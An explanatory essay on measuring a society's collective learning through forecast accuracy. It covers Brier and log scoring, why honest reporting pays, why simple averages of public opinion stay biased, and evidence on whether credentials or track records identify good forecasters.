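# Measuring what a society learns by weighting forecasters by their track records

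## Collective learning as improving prediction

A society's collective learning is the growth of what its members together know about the world. One way to measure it is by how well they predict future events. A research body asks many people how likely various events are, combines the answers into a single probability for each event, and later compares the probabilities with what happened. It repeats this each year with new questions. If the combined predictions come closer to the outcomes over time, and not just because the questions have become easier, the society has learned something about the subjects those questions cover.

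The result depends heavily on whose answers count. A plain average of forecasts for next year's wheat price gives a grain trader's answer the same weight as that of someone who has never thought about wheat. The proposal is to weight each person's answer by how accurate their earlier predictions were, ignoring degrees and job titles. Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher argued in the late 1950s that an expert should have a predictive record, but no statistical office or institute appears to publish a yearly measure of learning based on such records. Most of the components for such a measure exist, though the amount of evidence behind them varies.

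### Why prediction

Figures that governments already collect, such as the number of scientific papers, the number of patents and the average years of schooling, are imperfect measures of learning because they can rise while understanding stays the same. A laboratory can split one finding across three papers, a firm can file patents to block a rival, and a school system can keep teenagers for an extra year and teach them very little. Rogers (2022) argues in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* that citation counts similarly track scientific progress indirectly at best, and that the social dynamics of large groups distort them.

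A prediction that includes a date and a number can be scored, and the forecaster cannot adjust it afterwards. If somebody wrote in January that inflation had an 80% chance of falling below 3% by December, the forecast can be scored in December, and the score will not depend on the forecaster's prestige. Researchers have plenty of room to adjust their claims after the fact. One habit Rogers lists is presenting a hypothesis as if it had come before the results that suggested it. In ordinary commentary, loose wording also leaves room for adjustment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and a co-author pointed out in an *Economist* article, which appears in The Living Library's *The Good Judgment Project*, that "may" or "possible" can stand for anything from 0.001% to 60% or 70%.

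Some learning produces no forecasts, as when a historian works out why an empire fell. Rogers grants that such exploratory research can be worth as much as research that tests predictions. So a measure based on prediction covers only part of what a society knows. Its appeal is that the people who compile it cannot decide the result, at least if they cannot pick questions that will make the result look good.

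### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date, as a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). Weather forecasters were among the first to need a way to score such forecasts. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability* that checking forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because people could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was.

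The scale that now carries Brier's name is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. According to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version to check its rain forecasts. Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for "happens" to the squared gap for "does not happen". On a yes-or-no question this doubles every score, so scores range from 0 to 2.

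The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. In an invented example from Rogers, one group of climate modellers gives a 90% chance that Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes in a year, and a rival group gives 10%. If Kansas does have that many, the groups' log scores are about −0.11 and −2.30. A forecaster who said 50% would get about −0.69 either way.

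The log score penalizes extremely confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose one person gives 95% and another 99.9% to an event that fails to happen. Their Brier scores are similar, at 0.90 and nearly 1.00, but their log scores are −3.0 and −6.9. A person who said 100% would get minus infinity, which no later success could offset, so Rogers would cap forecasts at about 99.9999%. For a survey of ordinary people, the Brier score is probably the safer choice, since one careless "100%" could otherwise outweigh hundreds of sensible answers.

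Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Collective forecasts can also be well calibrated. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about one million settled contracts on four prediction markets, found that market probabilities closely matched the frequencies across twelve subject areas, despite some systematic biases.

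Calibration alone is a weak test of knowledge. Suppose forecasters assess 200 possible events, of which 60 happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely, and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% for 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 150, of which 15 happen. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

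### Why honesty pays

A measure of what people know is not much use if its scoring rewards them for misreporting their beliefs. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if doing so always worsens it. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, traces such rules to meteorology and notes their later use in economics to elicit people's beliefs.

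A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance might wonder whether to report something bolder. The table gives the forecaster's expected score for four possible reports. The last column uses the plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it, a rule that looks just as reasonable. For the Brier score and the plain gap, lower is better.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected plain gap |
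|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 0.7 has a 70% chance of scoring 0.09 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.49, for an expected score of 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens the expected score by the same amount as retreating to 0.5. If the score were simply the gap between forecast and outcome, the same person would do best by claiming certainty, so a survey scored that way would encourage people to overstate their beliefs.

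The algebra behind the Brier column is short. If the real belief is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a scheme for testing AI forecasters, relies on this property and contrasts it with trading profit, which a trader can raise by betting heavily on near-certainties without predicting any better. Markets in effect weight opinions by wealth rather than by accuracy. The penalty ensures honest reporting only from people who want the best expected score, and someone who only cares about finishing first in a contest may still prefer a wild guess.

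The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), reflects uncertainty that honest forecasting cannot remove, and it complicates any measure of learning. Even a perfectly informed forecaster averages 0.25 on coin-flips and 0.0475 on events with a true chance of 95%. A society could therefore appear to become five times better at prediction without learning anything, by moving from coin-flips to near-certainties. Falling scores count as learning only after a comparison with some simple forecast on the same questions, which the skill score provides.

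### From three forecasts to one

A collective forecast is one probability or estimate that combines the predictions of many people. The simplest version is an average in which everyone counts equally. Track-record weighting gives more influence to people who scored well on earlier questions.

Suppose Ana gives an event a probability of 0.9, Ben 0.6 and Chloe 0.3. On past questions Ana has done best and Chloe worst, so Ana gets a weight of 0.6, Ben 0.3 and Chloe 0.1. The weighted forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, compared with a simple average of 0.6.

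| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Simple average | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

The event happens, and weighting looks like a clear success because it reduces the squared error from 0.16 to 0.0625. Had the event not happened, weighting would have looked like a mistake, raising the error from 0.36 to 0.5625. The possible loss (about 0.20) is roughly twice the possible gain (about 0.10). Over many questions like this one, the weighted forecast has a lower average error only if such events happen more than 67.5% of the time, the midpoint between the unweighted forecast of 0.6 and the weighted forecast of 0.75. A single outcome provides almost no evidence about whether they happen that often.

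The same goes for the weights. If Ana's record consisted of one lucky answer, a weight of 0.6 would reward luck. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky guessers, which took nine months in one formal setting. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament designers with enough resources to recruit thousands of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that settle within six to nine months, and pick the top 2% once all the outcomes are known. The weights also have to come from earlier questions, because anybody can build a very accurate forecast by choosing the weights after the event.

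### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on weighting forecasters by their track records comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It competed in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that five teams and a control group gave probabilities on geopolitical questions, most of which looked more than a month but less than a year ahead. Brand, in *All it takes to improve forecasting is KEEP SCORE*, says there were five hundred questions. The project recruited thousands of online volunteers, picked out the top 2% each year as "superforecasters", and gave skilled forecasters more weight when it combined the answers. It beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in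 the second. Kokotajlo interprets these figures as reductions in the Brier score, which the project calculated on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. The margins reflect training and teamwork as well as weighting, so they do not show what weighting achieves alone.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Among several similar proposals, Rogers's comes closest to a prediction-based measure of learning. It describes a public database, Ex Quaerum, in which scientists pose questions about future results, record dated probabilities and later vote on the outcomes. Anyone could then look up how accurate a field's predictions had been and whether its members had come to agree. Participants earn points for accuracy, but only on questions where their forecasts differed beforehand and most of them agree on the outcome afterwards. This keeps them from earning points on easy questions, since a group that all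 says 90% gets nothing. The weakness is that the participants decide the outcomes on which they are scored. The points also build a reputation without giving anyone more weight in a combined forecast. Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm*, simulated the scheme and found that the experts moved towards the truth as long as rewards mattered enough to them and bias stayed below a threshold. But the model assumes that believing the true theory leads to better predictions, and no real scientists took part.

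In the essay *Epistemic Progress*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gooen (2020) called for indices of "epistemic abilities" that researchers could track over time and compare between communities, but did not explain how to build one. A reader replied that forecasters who set their own questions can hide their misses on hard problems among many easy successes, and suggested drawing the questions from newspapers.

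Rudan and Kerr (2026), in *Towards an Ideometrics-Based General Theory of Human Progress*, want to measure how well a society picks ideas. Their index multiplies four quantities: the quality of the ideas people generate, how accurately they evaluate them, how faithfully they choose the best-rated ones, and how well they carry them out. Progress then depends on whether the chosen ideas turn out to be worth more than the average of all the ideas on offer. Like weighting forecasters by their track records, this approach holds that judgements should be checked against later outcomes. But Rudan and Kerr rely on large crowds of knowledgeable experts (or AI) to judge ideas, not on people with a record of being right, and the values they put into the formula are assumptions.

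The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Wanted* anticipated the case for giving forecasters unequal influence. It reported that most of the value in a forecasting system called DAGGRE came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants, and not necessarily those a recruiter would have picked from their résumés. Futurescape's *The tournament* compared predictions about human welfare by the public, experts and superforecasters with the trends that followed. *Predicting progress* tracked 520 people through a three-year tournament on similar subjects to find out what distinguishes accurate forecasters. These related projects compare people or groups, whereas the full proposal follows one collective forecast over the years.

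### The task in order

1. Choose a set of questions, and write down in advance the date and the source that will settle each one.
2. Collect a dated probability from every participant on the questions they answer.
3. Work out each participant's weight from questions that have already settled. In the first round there are none, so everybody counts equally.
4. Combine the answers into one collective forecast per question, and publish or lock it before the outcome is known.
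5. Wait for the outcomes, then score the collective forecast and every individual one.
6. Compare the collective score with that of a simple forecast on the same questions, to allow for how hard they were.
7. Update the track records, draw new questions by the same method, and repeat for long enough to tell a trend from a lucky year.

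## Why a simple average of public opinion misleads

In the first round of a yearly forecasting survey, nobody has a track record, so everyone counts equally. A simple average is easy to calculate and avoids accusations of favouritism, and large crowds have a reputation for accuracy, but on many questions the public's errors are neither independent of one another nor centred on the truth. Averaging works well when both conditions hold, because the guesses that are too high then balance those that are too low.

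### The ox at Plymouth

Much of the simple average's reputation goes back to a competition at a livestock show. The statistician Francis Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 guesses of how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Competitors had paid sixpence each to enter, and the closest guesses won prizes. Galton reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the original papers and corrected the median to 1,208 lb and the weight to 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, and only one competitor was as accurate.

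Most individual guesses were much worse, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If 787 guesses with that spread are independent and centre on the truth, their average will typically be wrong by about 62/√787, or 2.2 lb. An error of a few pounds would therefore have been normal, and the exact hit was lucky.

This crowd may not have been made up of ordinary people. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader in Cornwall, wrote to the journal *Nature* that most people who entered such contests probably worked with cattle, and that many competed often, compared notes and corrected their later guesses. One butcher's son, not yet thirteen, was among the best judges in the district. Galton replied in *Ballot Box* (1907) that about 800 competitors were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were too wild, but admitted he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future entry cards ask for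 the competitor's occupation. So the most famous success of averaging may have come from people with years of practice and regular feedback, which a random sample of adults lacks on most questions about the economy or foreign affairs.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

A short derivation shows what a larger crowd can and cannot do. Suppose *N* people estimate the same quantity. Each person's estimate is the truth, plus an error *b* that everyone shares (the bias), plus a personal error *e* (the noise). The noise is zero on average, has variance *s*², and is independent from one person to the next. The error of the average is then

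*b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ)/*N*.

Squaring this gives three terms. The first is *b*². The second multiplies *b* by the average noise, and its expected value is zero. The third is the square of the average noise. The variances of independent errors add up to *Ns*², and dividing the sum of the errors by *N* divides its variance by *N*², which leaves *s*²/*N*. So

expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *s*²/*N*.

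With a bias of 10 points and noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, the figures are as follows.

| People | Squared bias | Remaining noise | Expected squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 100.4 | 10.0 |

Averaging the estimates of the first ten people roughly halves the typical error, but adding the last nine hundred barely reduces it further, because almost all of the remaining error is bias, which averaging does not remove.

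Real biases differ somewhat from person to person, so averaging the answers of a mixed group can remove part of them. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), if the biases of *k* judges have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaging removes as much bias as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges would. Twelve judges with similar training and a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging also cuts their random noise to 29% of one judge's, so the result looks precise but is nearly as biased as a single judge's answer. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people remove less bias than ten independent judges would.

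The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of professional economists can be used to estimate how far real forecasters fall short of independence. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, split it into 15,455 contests, with about 35 forecasters each on average. A forecaster picked at random had an average error of about 22%. If errors had been independent and centred on the truth, the group average would have had an error of roughly 4%, since √35 is about 6. Its actual error was 20%. Much of the shared error is probably nobody's fault, since an unexpected recession surprises every forecaster at once. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), likewise concluded that assuming unbiased estimates makes the crowd's advantage far larger than it is in the data.

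Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also looked for a link between lopsided sets of forecasts and large collective errors, and found almost none. They take this as further evidence against the idea that individual errors cancel out, but it is weaker evidence, because a symmetrical set of guesses can still centre on the wrong number.

An average does come with one guarantee, the diversity prediction theorem:

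squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose three people guess 40, 50 and 60 when the truth is 80. The squared error of their average is 900, which is the mean of their individual squared errors (967) minus the variance of their guesses (67). Since variance is never negative, the average's squared error can never exceed that mean. This is true by arithmetic, even for a crowd that knows nothing. The average here is still off by 30, while the person who guessed 60 is off by only 20.

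It is easy to overrate crowds. In the Philadelphia survey, the mean forecast beat every participant in only 1.5% of contests. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that people remember the successes. They cite three small experiments in which crowds' estimates were off by 16.5% for the number of sweets in a jar, 1.8% for the length of a paper strip and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. Someone who had heard only about the paper strip would overestimate how accurate crowds are.

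### When the majority is usually wrong

For yes-or-no questions there is an older argument in favour of large numbers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter independently has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join and approaches certainty. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.6 that is 0.648. The same calculation for larger groups, with the result when *p* is 0.4 alongside, gives:

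| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If the typical voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Blind guessing would be right half the time, but people do worse than that when something misleads many of them in the same direction. If a few shocking murders fill the news in a year when violent crime is falling, most people might expect crime to rise. A poll of a million of them would be no more accurate than a poll of a thousand.

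Secret voting does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to each other can still rely on the same evidence, concepts and assumptions, which makes their errors coincide. It describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which voters are right more often than not on most questions but not on all of them. Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward and each voter is right on them 70% of the time, while the other 20% are misleading and each voter is right on them 30% of the time. An individual is then right on 62% of all the questions. A huge crowd gets every straightforward question right and every misleading one wrong, so adding more voters cannot raise its score above 80%.

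Condorcet's theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others join who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The group would do better to follow the first person alone, even though both newcomers do better than chance.

### Economists and the public on school spending

A large German study shows how big the shared error of a representative sample can be. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 adults to predict the results of a survey on school spending. In the 2020 survey, 3,133 people, randomly divided into three groups, said whether public spending on schools should rise. The first group received no information about current spending, the second learned that it was €7,300 per pupil per year,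 and the third could click a link to see the figure.

The forecasters read the exact questions and predicted what share of each group would favour an increase. The public's figures below come from the 1,024 people who made their predictions without help.

| Survey group | Actual support | Economists' average prediction | Public's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
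| Learned the spending figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to see the figure | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The public's average for the group without information was 30 points too low. Hardly any of this error was noise, since the average had a standard error of about 0.9 points. In the formula above, noise contributed about 0.8 to a squared error of more than 900. Surveying ten times as many people would have reduced the noise but not the bias. The economists also shared a bias, but it was smaller, at about 12 points.

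There was a similar gap in beliefs about spending itself. The public's average guess was €4,684 per pupil, 36% below the true figure, while the economists' was €7,646, about 5% above it.

The public did little better at predicting how the survey groups would differ. Learning the spending figure reduced support by 18 points, and the offer of a link reduced it by 5. The economists expected drops of 16 and 12 points, correctly ranking the two effects. The public expected 6 and 7, narrowly getting the order wrong, but its estimate for the link was closer than the economists'. Only 23% of the people who had the link clicked on it, which may be why both groups overestimated its effect.

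This evidence comes from one survey on one subject in one country, and the three predictions are closely related, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other topics. The study compares professors with the public, and no one in it had a forecasting record. The professors' advantage does not show that credentials are the best way to find good forecasters.

### Training, effort and a starting figure

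The public might have predicted badly because they lacked training, did not try very hard, or had no idea what a plausible number would be. The reason matters for a measure of learning because, if people were careless, a low score mostly reflects how the survey was run, and better incentives would fix it.

Grewenig and colleagues tested some of this by giving other randomly chosen members of the public a form of help. Some could earn €1 for a correct prediction. Some saw an anchor (a starting number), which was the 78% support that a similar survey had found in 2019. Others answered the spending survey themselves before predicting its results. The researchers also compared people by education and by how they explained their answers. The table shows average predictions for the survey group that received no information.

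| Forecasters | Average prediction (actual support 77%) |
|---|---|
| Public, no help | 47% |
| Public, €1 for a correct prediction | 50% |
| Public, saw the 2019 figure of 78% | 53% |
| Public, answered the survey first | 48% |
| Public, no help, without a university entrance qualification | 44% |
| Public, no help, with a university entrance qualification | 52% |
| Public, no help, relied on gut feeling | 44% |
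| Public, no help, used knowledge or deduction | 57% |
| Economists | 65% |

A one-euro payment closed about a tenth of the public's 30-point gap. This suggests that lack of effort was a small part of the problem, although such a small payment is a weak test. Among unpaid participants, those who reported making a particular effort predicted better, but 91% of the public already said they had made one, compared with 77% of the economists.

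The anchor closed only about a fifth of the gap, which is surprising because anyone who repeated the 78% would have been within a point of the right answer and beaten the economists. Many people must have overlooked the figure, distrusted it or failed to see why it mattered. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering people a sensible starting figure, and the effect of using one could be much larger.

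About half the public relied on gut feeling, and their average was 13 points lower than that of people who reasoned from knowledge or worked the answer out. The study did not assign people to a way of thinking or a level of schooling, so those comparisons may partly reflect other differences between them. When the factors were considered together, errors were about 5 points smaller for people who used knowledge or deduction rather than gut feeling, 4 points smaller for those with the anchor, 3 points smaller for those with higher education and about 1 point smaller for those with the payment. The expected error for a respondent with none of these advantages was about 31 points. If the effects added up, which the study did not test, someone with all four would still be wrong by about 18 points.

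The economists' remaining advantage may come from training, but apparently not from training in the subject. The nine economists who specialised in education predicted much the same as their colleagues, and the fifteen who went by gut feeling were no less accurate than those who reasoned. More information did not obviously help the public either. People who said they had searched online or knew of related studies made worse predictions than the rest. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that the economists have a general skill at forecasting. That fits the results, but people who become professors differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and the study cannot separate those differences from the effect of training.

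### How averaging dilutes knowledge

Suppose one-tenth of a crowd predicts as the economists did and the rest predict as the public did without help. The average is

0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 47% = 48.8%.

The average is still 28 points too low. Some people in this crowd know much more than others, but that is hard to see from the average alone.

The effect on a measure of learning is worse. Suppose that over ten years the expert tenth improves until its average prediction is right, at 77%, while everybody else stays the same. The crowd's average rises by 1.2 points, to 50%. If the experts instead learn nothing and the other nine-tenths move 2 points closer to the truth, the average rises by 1.8 points. A simple average therefore mostly measures how widely knowledge has spread. A ministry of education might prefer that measure, but the average could stay flat through a decade of discoveries.

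Using the median instead would not help. It limits the effect of a few absurd answers, but with nine-tenths of the crowd in one group, the median will nearly always be typical of that group.

*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) uses a general version of this example, based on a result that Palley and Soll proved in 2019. Everyone in the model shares some information, and a fraction *p* of the crowd, the "mavens", also have private information, which they give a weight *w*. In a very large crowd, averaging brings the mavens' private information close to the truth, but the error in the shared information remains. Everyone repeats the shared information, so the average counts it many times over. The squared error of the simple average is (1 − *pw*)² times what it would be without any mavens. If a tenth of the crowd are mavens and give their private information half the weight, this factor is 0.95², or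 about 0.90, so their knowledge removes only about a tenth of the squared error.

### When everyone should count equally

Untrained people can still be useful forecasters, because they sometimes hold relevant information that experts lack. For example, each household knows something about its own plans to move next year, but no economist knows every household's plans. In such cases, a simple average of a large sample collects information that is available nowhere else, provided that people answer from their own circumstances and not from the same newspaper article.

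The public may also compare things well while getting the level wrong. DellaVigna and Pope found this with online workers who predicted the results of an experiment. If people overestimate two quantities, A and B, by the same amount *b*, the bias drops out of the difference:

(A + *b*) − (B + *b*) = A − B.

A crowd that misjudges how common burglary is could still be right about which of two cities has more of it, but this is not guaranteed. In the German study, the public's bias was 30 points for one group and 18 for another, which made its ranking of the groups less accurate.

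Even someone with a poor record can improve a group's average forecast if their errors are in the opposite direction from the others'. Suppose two economists predict 65% when the truth is 77%, and a third person predicts 95%. The third person's error is the largest, at 18 points, yet the average of all three is 75%, only 2 points off. Weights based only on individual accuracy would reduce this person's influence and lose some of the benefit. In the German study, the public's forecasts did not correct the economists' in this way, because the public's errors were in the same direction and larger.

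Equal weighting is most promising for questions on which many people have first-hand knowledge or regular feedback, and for comparisons between familiar things. It is a poor choice for unfamiliar quantities, for technical subjects that few people follow, and for anything on which one misleading story has reached nearly everybody. Equal weighting is also a reasonable default when nobody knows who the better forecasters are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any stand-in for competence may mislead, and that citizens without a university education might judge as well as those with one.

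## Track record instead of credentials

If averaging the whole public dilutes what the best-informed people know, a survey can give experts more influence, but someone has to decide who the experts are. Degrees, experience and reputation often help to separate experts from the public, but they are poor guides to which experts will forecast best. Scores on earlier forecasts seem to be a better guide, and the people who run a survey can use them without having to define an expert. They still have to choose the questions and the scoring rule, and those choices affect whose opinions count.

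### Five candidates for one job

A health ministry wants to know how likely it is that more than 20,000 people will go to hospital with flu next winter. It can afford one adviser, and five people apply.

| Candidate | Background | Definition of an expert that favours this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | Has just completed a doctorate in epidemiology | Credentials |
| Elena | Has nursed flu patients for thirty winters | Experience |
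| Farid | Is the person most flu researchers name as the best in their field | Reputation among peers |
| Greta | Has read almost everything that scientists have published about flu | Superior knowledge |
| Hugo | Is a retired insurance clerk with the lowest Brier score on 100 earlier health questions | Superior performance |

In practice, Farid would probably get the job. *Asking Better Questions* (2023), which recommends forecasting to decision-makers, notes that recognised experts tend to stand out for their reputation, experience and communication skills. These qualities are useful but do not ensure accurate predictions.

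In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, the statistician DeGroot (1987) admitted that most articles on expert opinion, including his own, never considered who should count as an expert. He described two extreme definitions. On the loosest, an expert is anyone who will give a prediction, so all five candidates qualify. On the strictest, an expert is someone whose probability the listener would adopt unchanged. That requires the listener to believe that the expert has at least the listener's relevant information and reasons from it as the listener would with the right training. The strict definition fails when two advisers disagree. The ministry might be willing to adopt either Farid's or Greta's forecast if it heard only one, but it cannot adopt both if Farid says 30% and Greta says 60%.

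### Knowing a subject and predicting well

Greta and Hugo are good at different things. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) uses Weinstein's 1993 distinction between "epistemic" experts, who can give strong justifications for claims in their field, and "performative" experts, who can carry out a skill well. The physicist Stephen Hawking is its example of an epistemic expert. Forecasting is a skill, so Hugo can be a performative expert even if he cannot explain how flu spreads.

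In *Experts*, the philosopher Grundmann tests several definitions of an expert against counterexamples. Defining experts by reputation fails because some geniuses go unrecognised and some charlatans have admirers. Defining them as people with more true beliefs than most would favour the gullible, who pick up many truths along with many falsehoods. Requiring few false beliefs would favour people who rarely form opinions. Requiring deep understanding would exclude the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many complex problems without proofs.

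Grundmann's most troublesome case is Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can correctly answer almost any mathematical question by asking his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician. Max is plainly not an expert. Grundmann therefore defines experts as people who have more relevant evidence than most people of their time, reason from it better, and are competent enough in absolute terms. This makes the astronomer Ptolemy an expert in his day, although schoolchildren now know things about the solar system that he did not. The phrenologist Franz Gall never qualifies, because nobody can judge personality from the shape of a skull.

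There is less reason to exclude Max from a collective forecast. If Andrew does not take part in the survey, Max's answers bring in Andrew's knowledge and deserve a high weight. If both take part, the survey counts Andrew's opinion twice, including his mistakes. A good track record is therefore evidence that someone's answers are useful, but it is little evidence of where those answers come from.

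Weiss and Shanteau define expertise by performance alone. In *Who's the Best?* (2014) they reject the idea that people become experts by passing some threshold after enough training and experience. They see expertise as a continuum, with the best performers as the experts. They compare a judge to a measuring instrument with three important properties:

- discrimination, which means giving different answers to different cases
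- consistency, which means giving the same answer to the same case
- validity, which means giving the right answer.

Weiss and Shanteau combine discrimination and consistency in an index that can be calculated without knowing the right answer, which is usually difficult to establish. But an astrologer who gives each star sign a different reading, and never changes it, would do well on both. Forecasting largely avoids this problem because forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes.

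Researchers at RAND, the American research organisation, were interested in measuring predictive performance much earlier. Olaf Helmer, whom RAND's catalogue lists as Helmer-Hirschberg, proposed an experiment to assess how reliably the available staff could predict (*An Experiment in Estimation*, 1947). Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) argued in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* that explanation and prediction have different logical structures in fields such as medicine, engineering and most of the social sciences. They recommended using expert judgement systematically in those fields, and wanted the experts to have a record of successful prediction as well as knowledge.

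Helmer did not always use track records himself. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) made the consensus depend on how competent people considered themselves to be. Self-ratings are available before anyone has had time to build a track record. Another RAND researcher, Brown (1970), warned that it may take many forecasts to tell accurate political, economic and military forecasters from inaccurate ones.

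### Do colleagues know who is accurate?

If experts could recognise the best judges among their colleagues, a survey could use peer ratings instead of waiting for track records. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can do this. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people working in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After briefly describing their training and experience, participants privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions. Members of each group then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, saw one another's answers, discussed them in most cases, and answered again.

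The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ratings were consistent even in workshops where most people were strangers and had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. Ratings rose with years of experience in all six workshops, but were clearly linked to number of publications in only two, and to qualifications in only two.

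The ratings were much less correlated with accuracy. Burgman and colleagues calculated the correlation in each workshop before and after discussion, and none of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. They concluded that status is a poor guide to performance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups had only 13 to 25 members. In a group of 20, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant, and one group of that size just missed this threshold. In nine of the twelve comparisons, people with higher ratings were more accurate. When the workshops are pooled, the correlation between higher status and greater accuracy is about 0.2, both before and after discussion, which would account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The true link may be somewhat stronger, since luck strongly affects scores over five to ten questions. The questions also concerned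 existing facts, such as unpublished experimental results, rather than future events.

Colleagues' ratings therefore probably contain some information, but not enough to justify relying on the top-rated person. After discussion, the group's average answer was about as accurate as that person's or better in all but one workshop, where it was slightly less accurate.

### Academics and a button-pressing task

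In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), the economists DellaVigna and Pope tested several kinds of credentials. Nearly 10,000 online workers had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately as often as they could, earning a point for each pair. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to 18 versions of the task, which differed mainly in one paragraph about why to try hard. One version offered a bonus of 10 cents per 100 points.

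DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 academics, mostly from behavioural economics and related fields, and 208 gave complete forecasts. The forecasters saw the average scores for three versions and predicted the averages for the other 15. Randomly chosen forecasters received $1,000 minus an amount proportional to their average squared error. Like the Brier score, this rule made honest answers the best strategy.

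Most of the academics did better than random guessing, but the usual signs of expertise did not identify the best forecasters.

| Sign of expertise | Result among academics |
|---|---|
| Academic rank | Full and associate professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors |
| Citations | The least-cited third was the most accurate |
| Field | Behavioural economists had no significant advantage |
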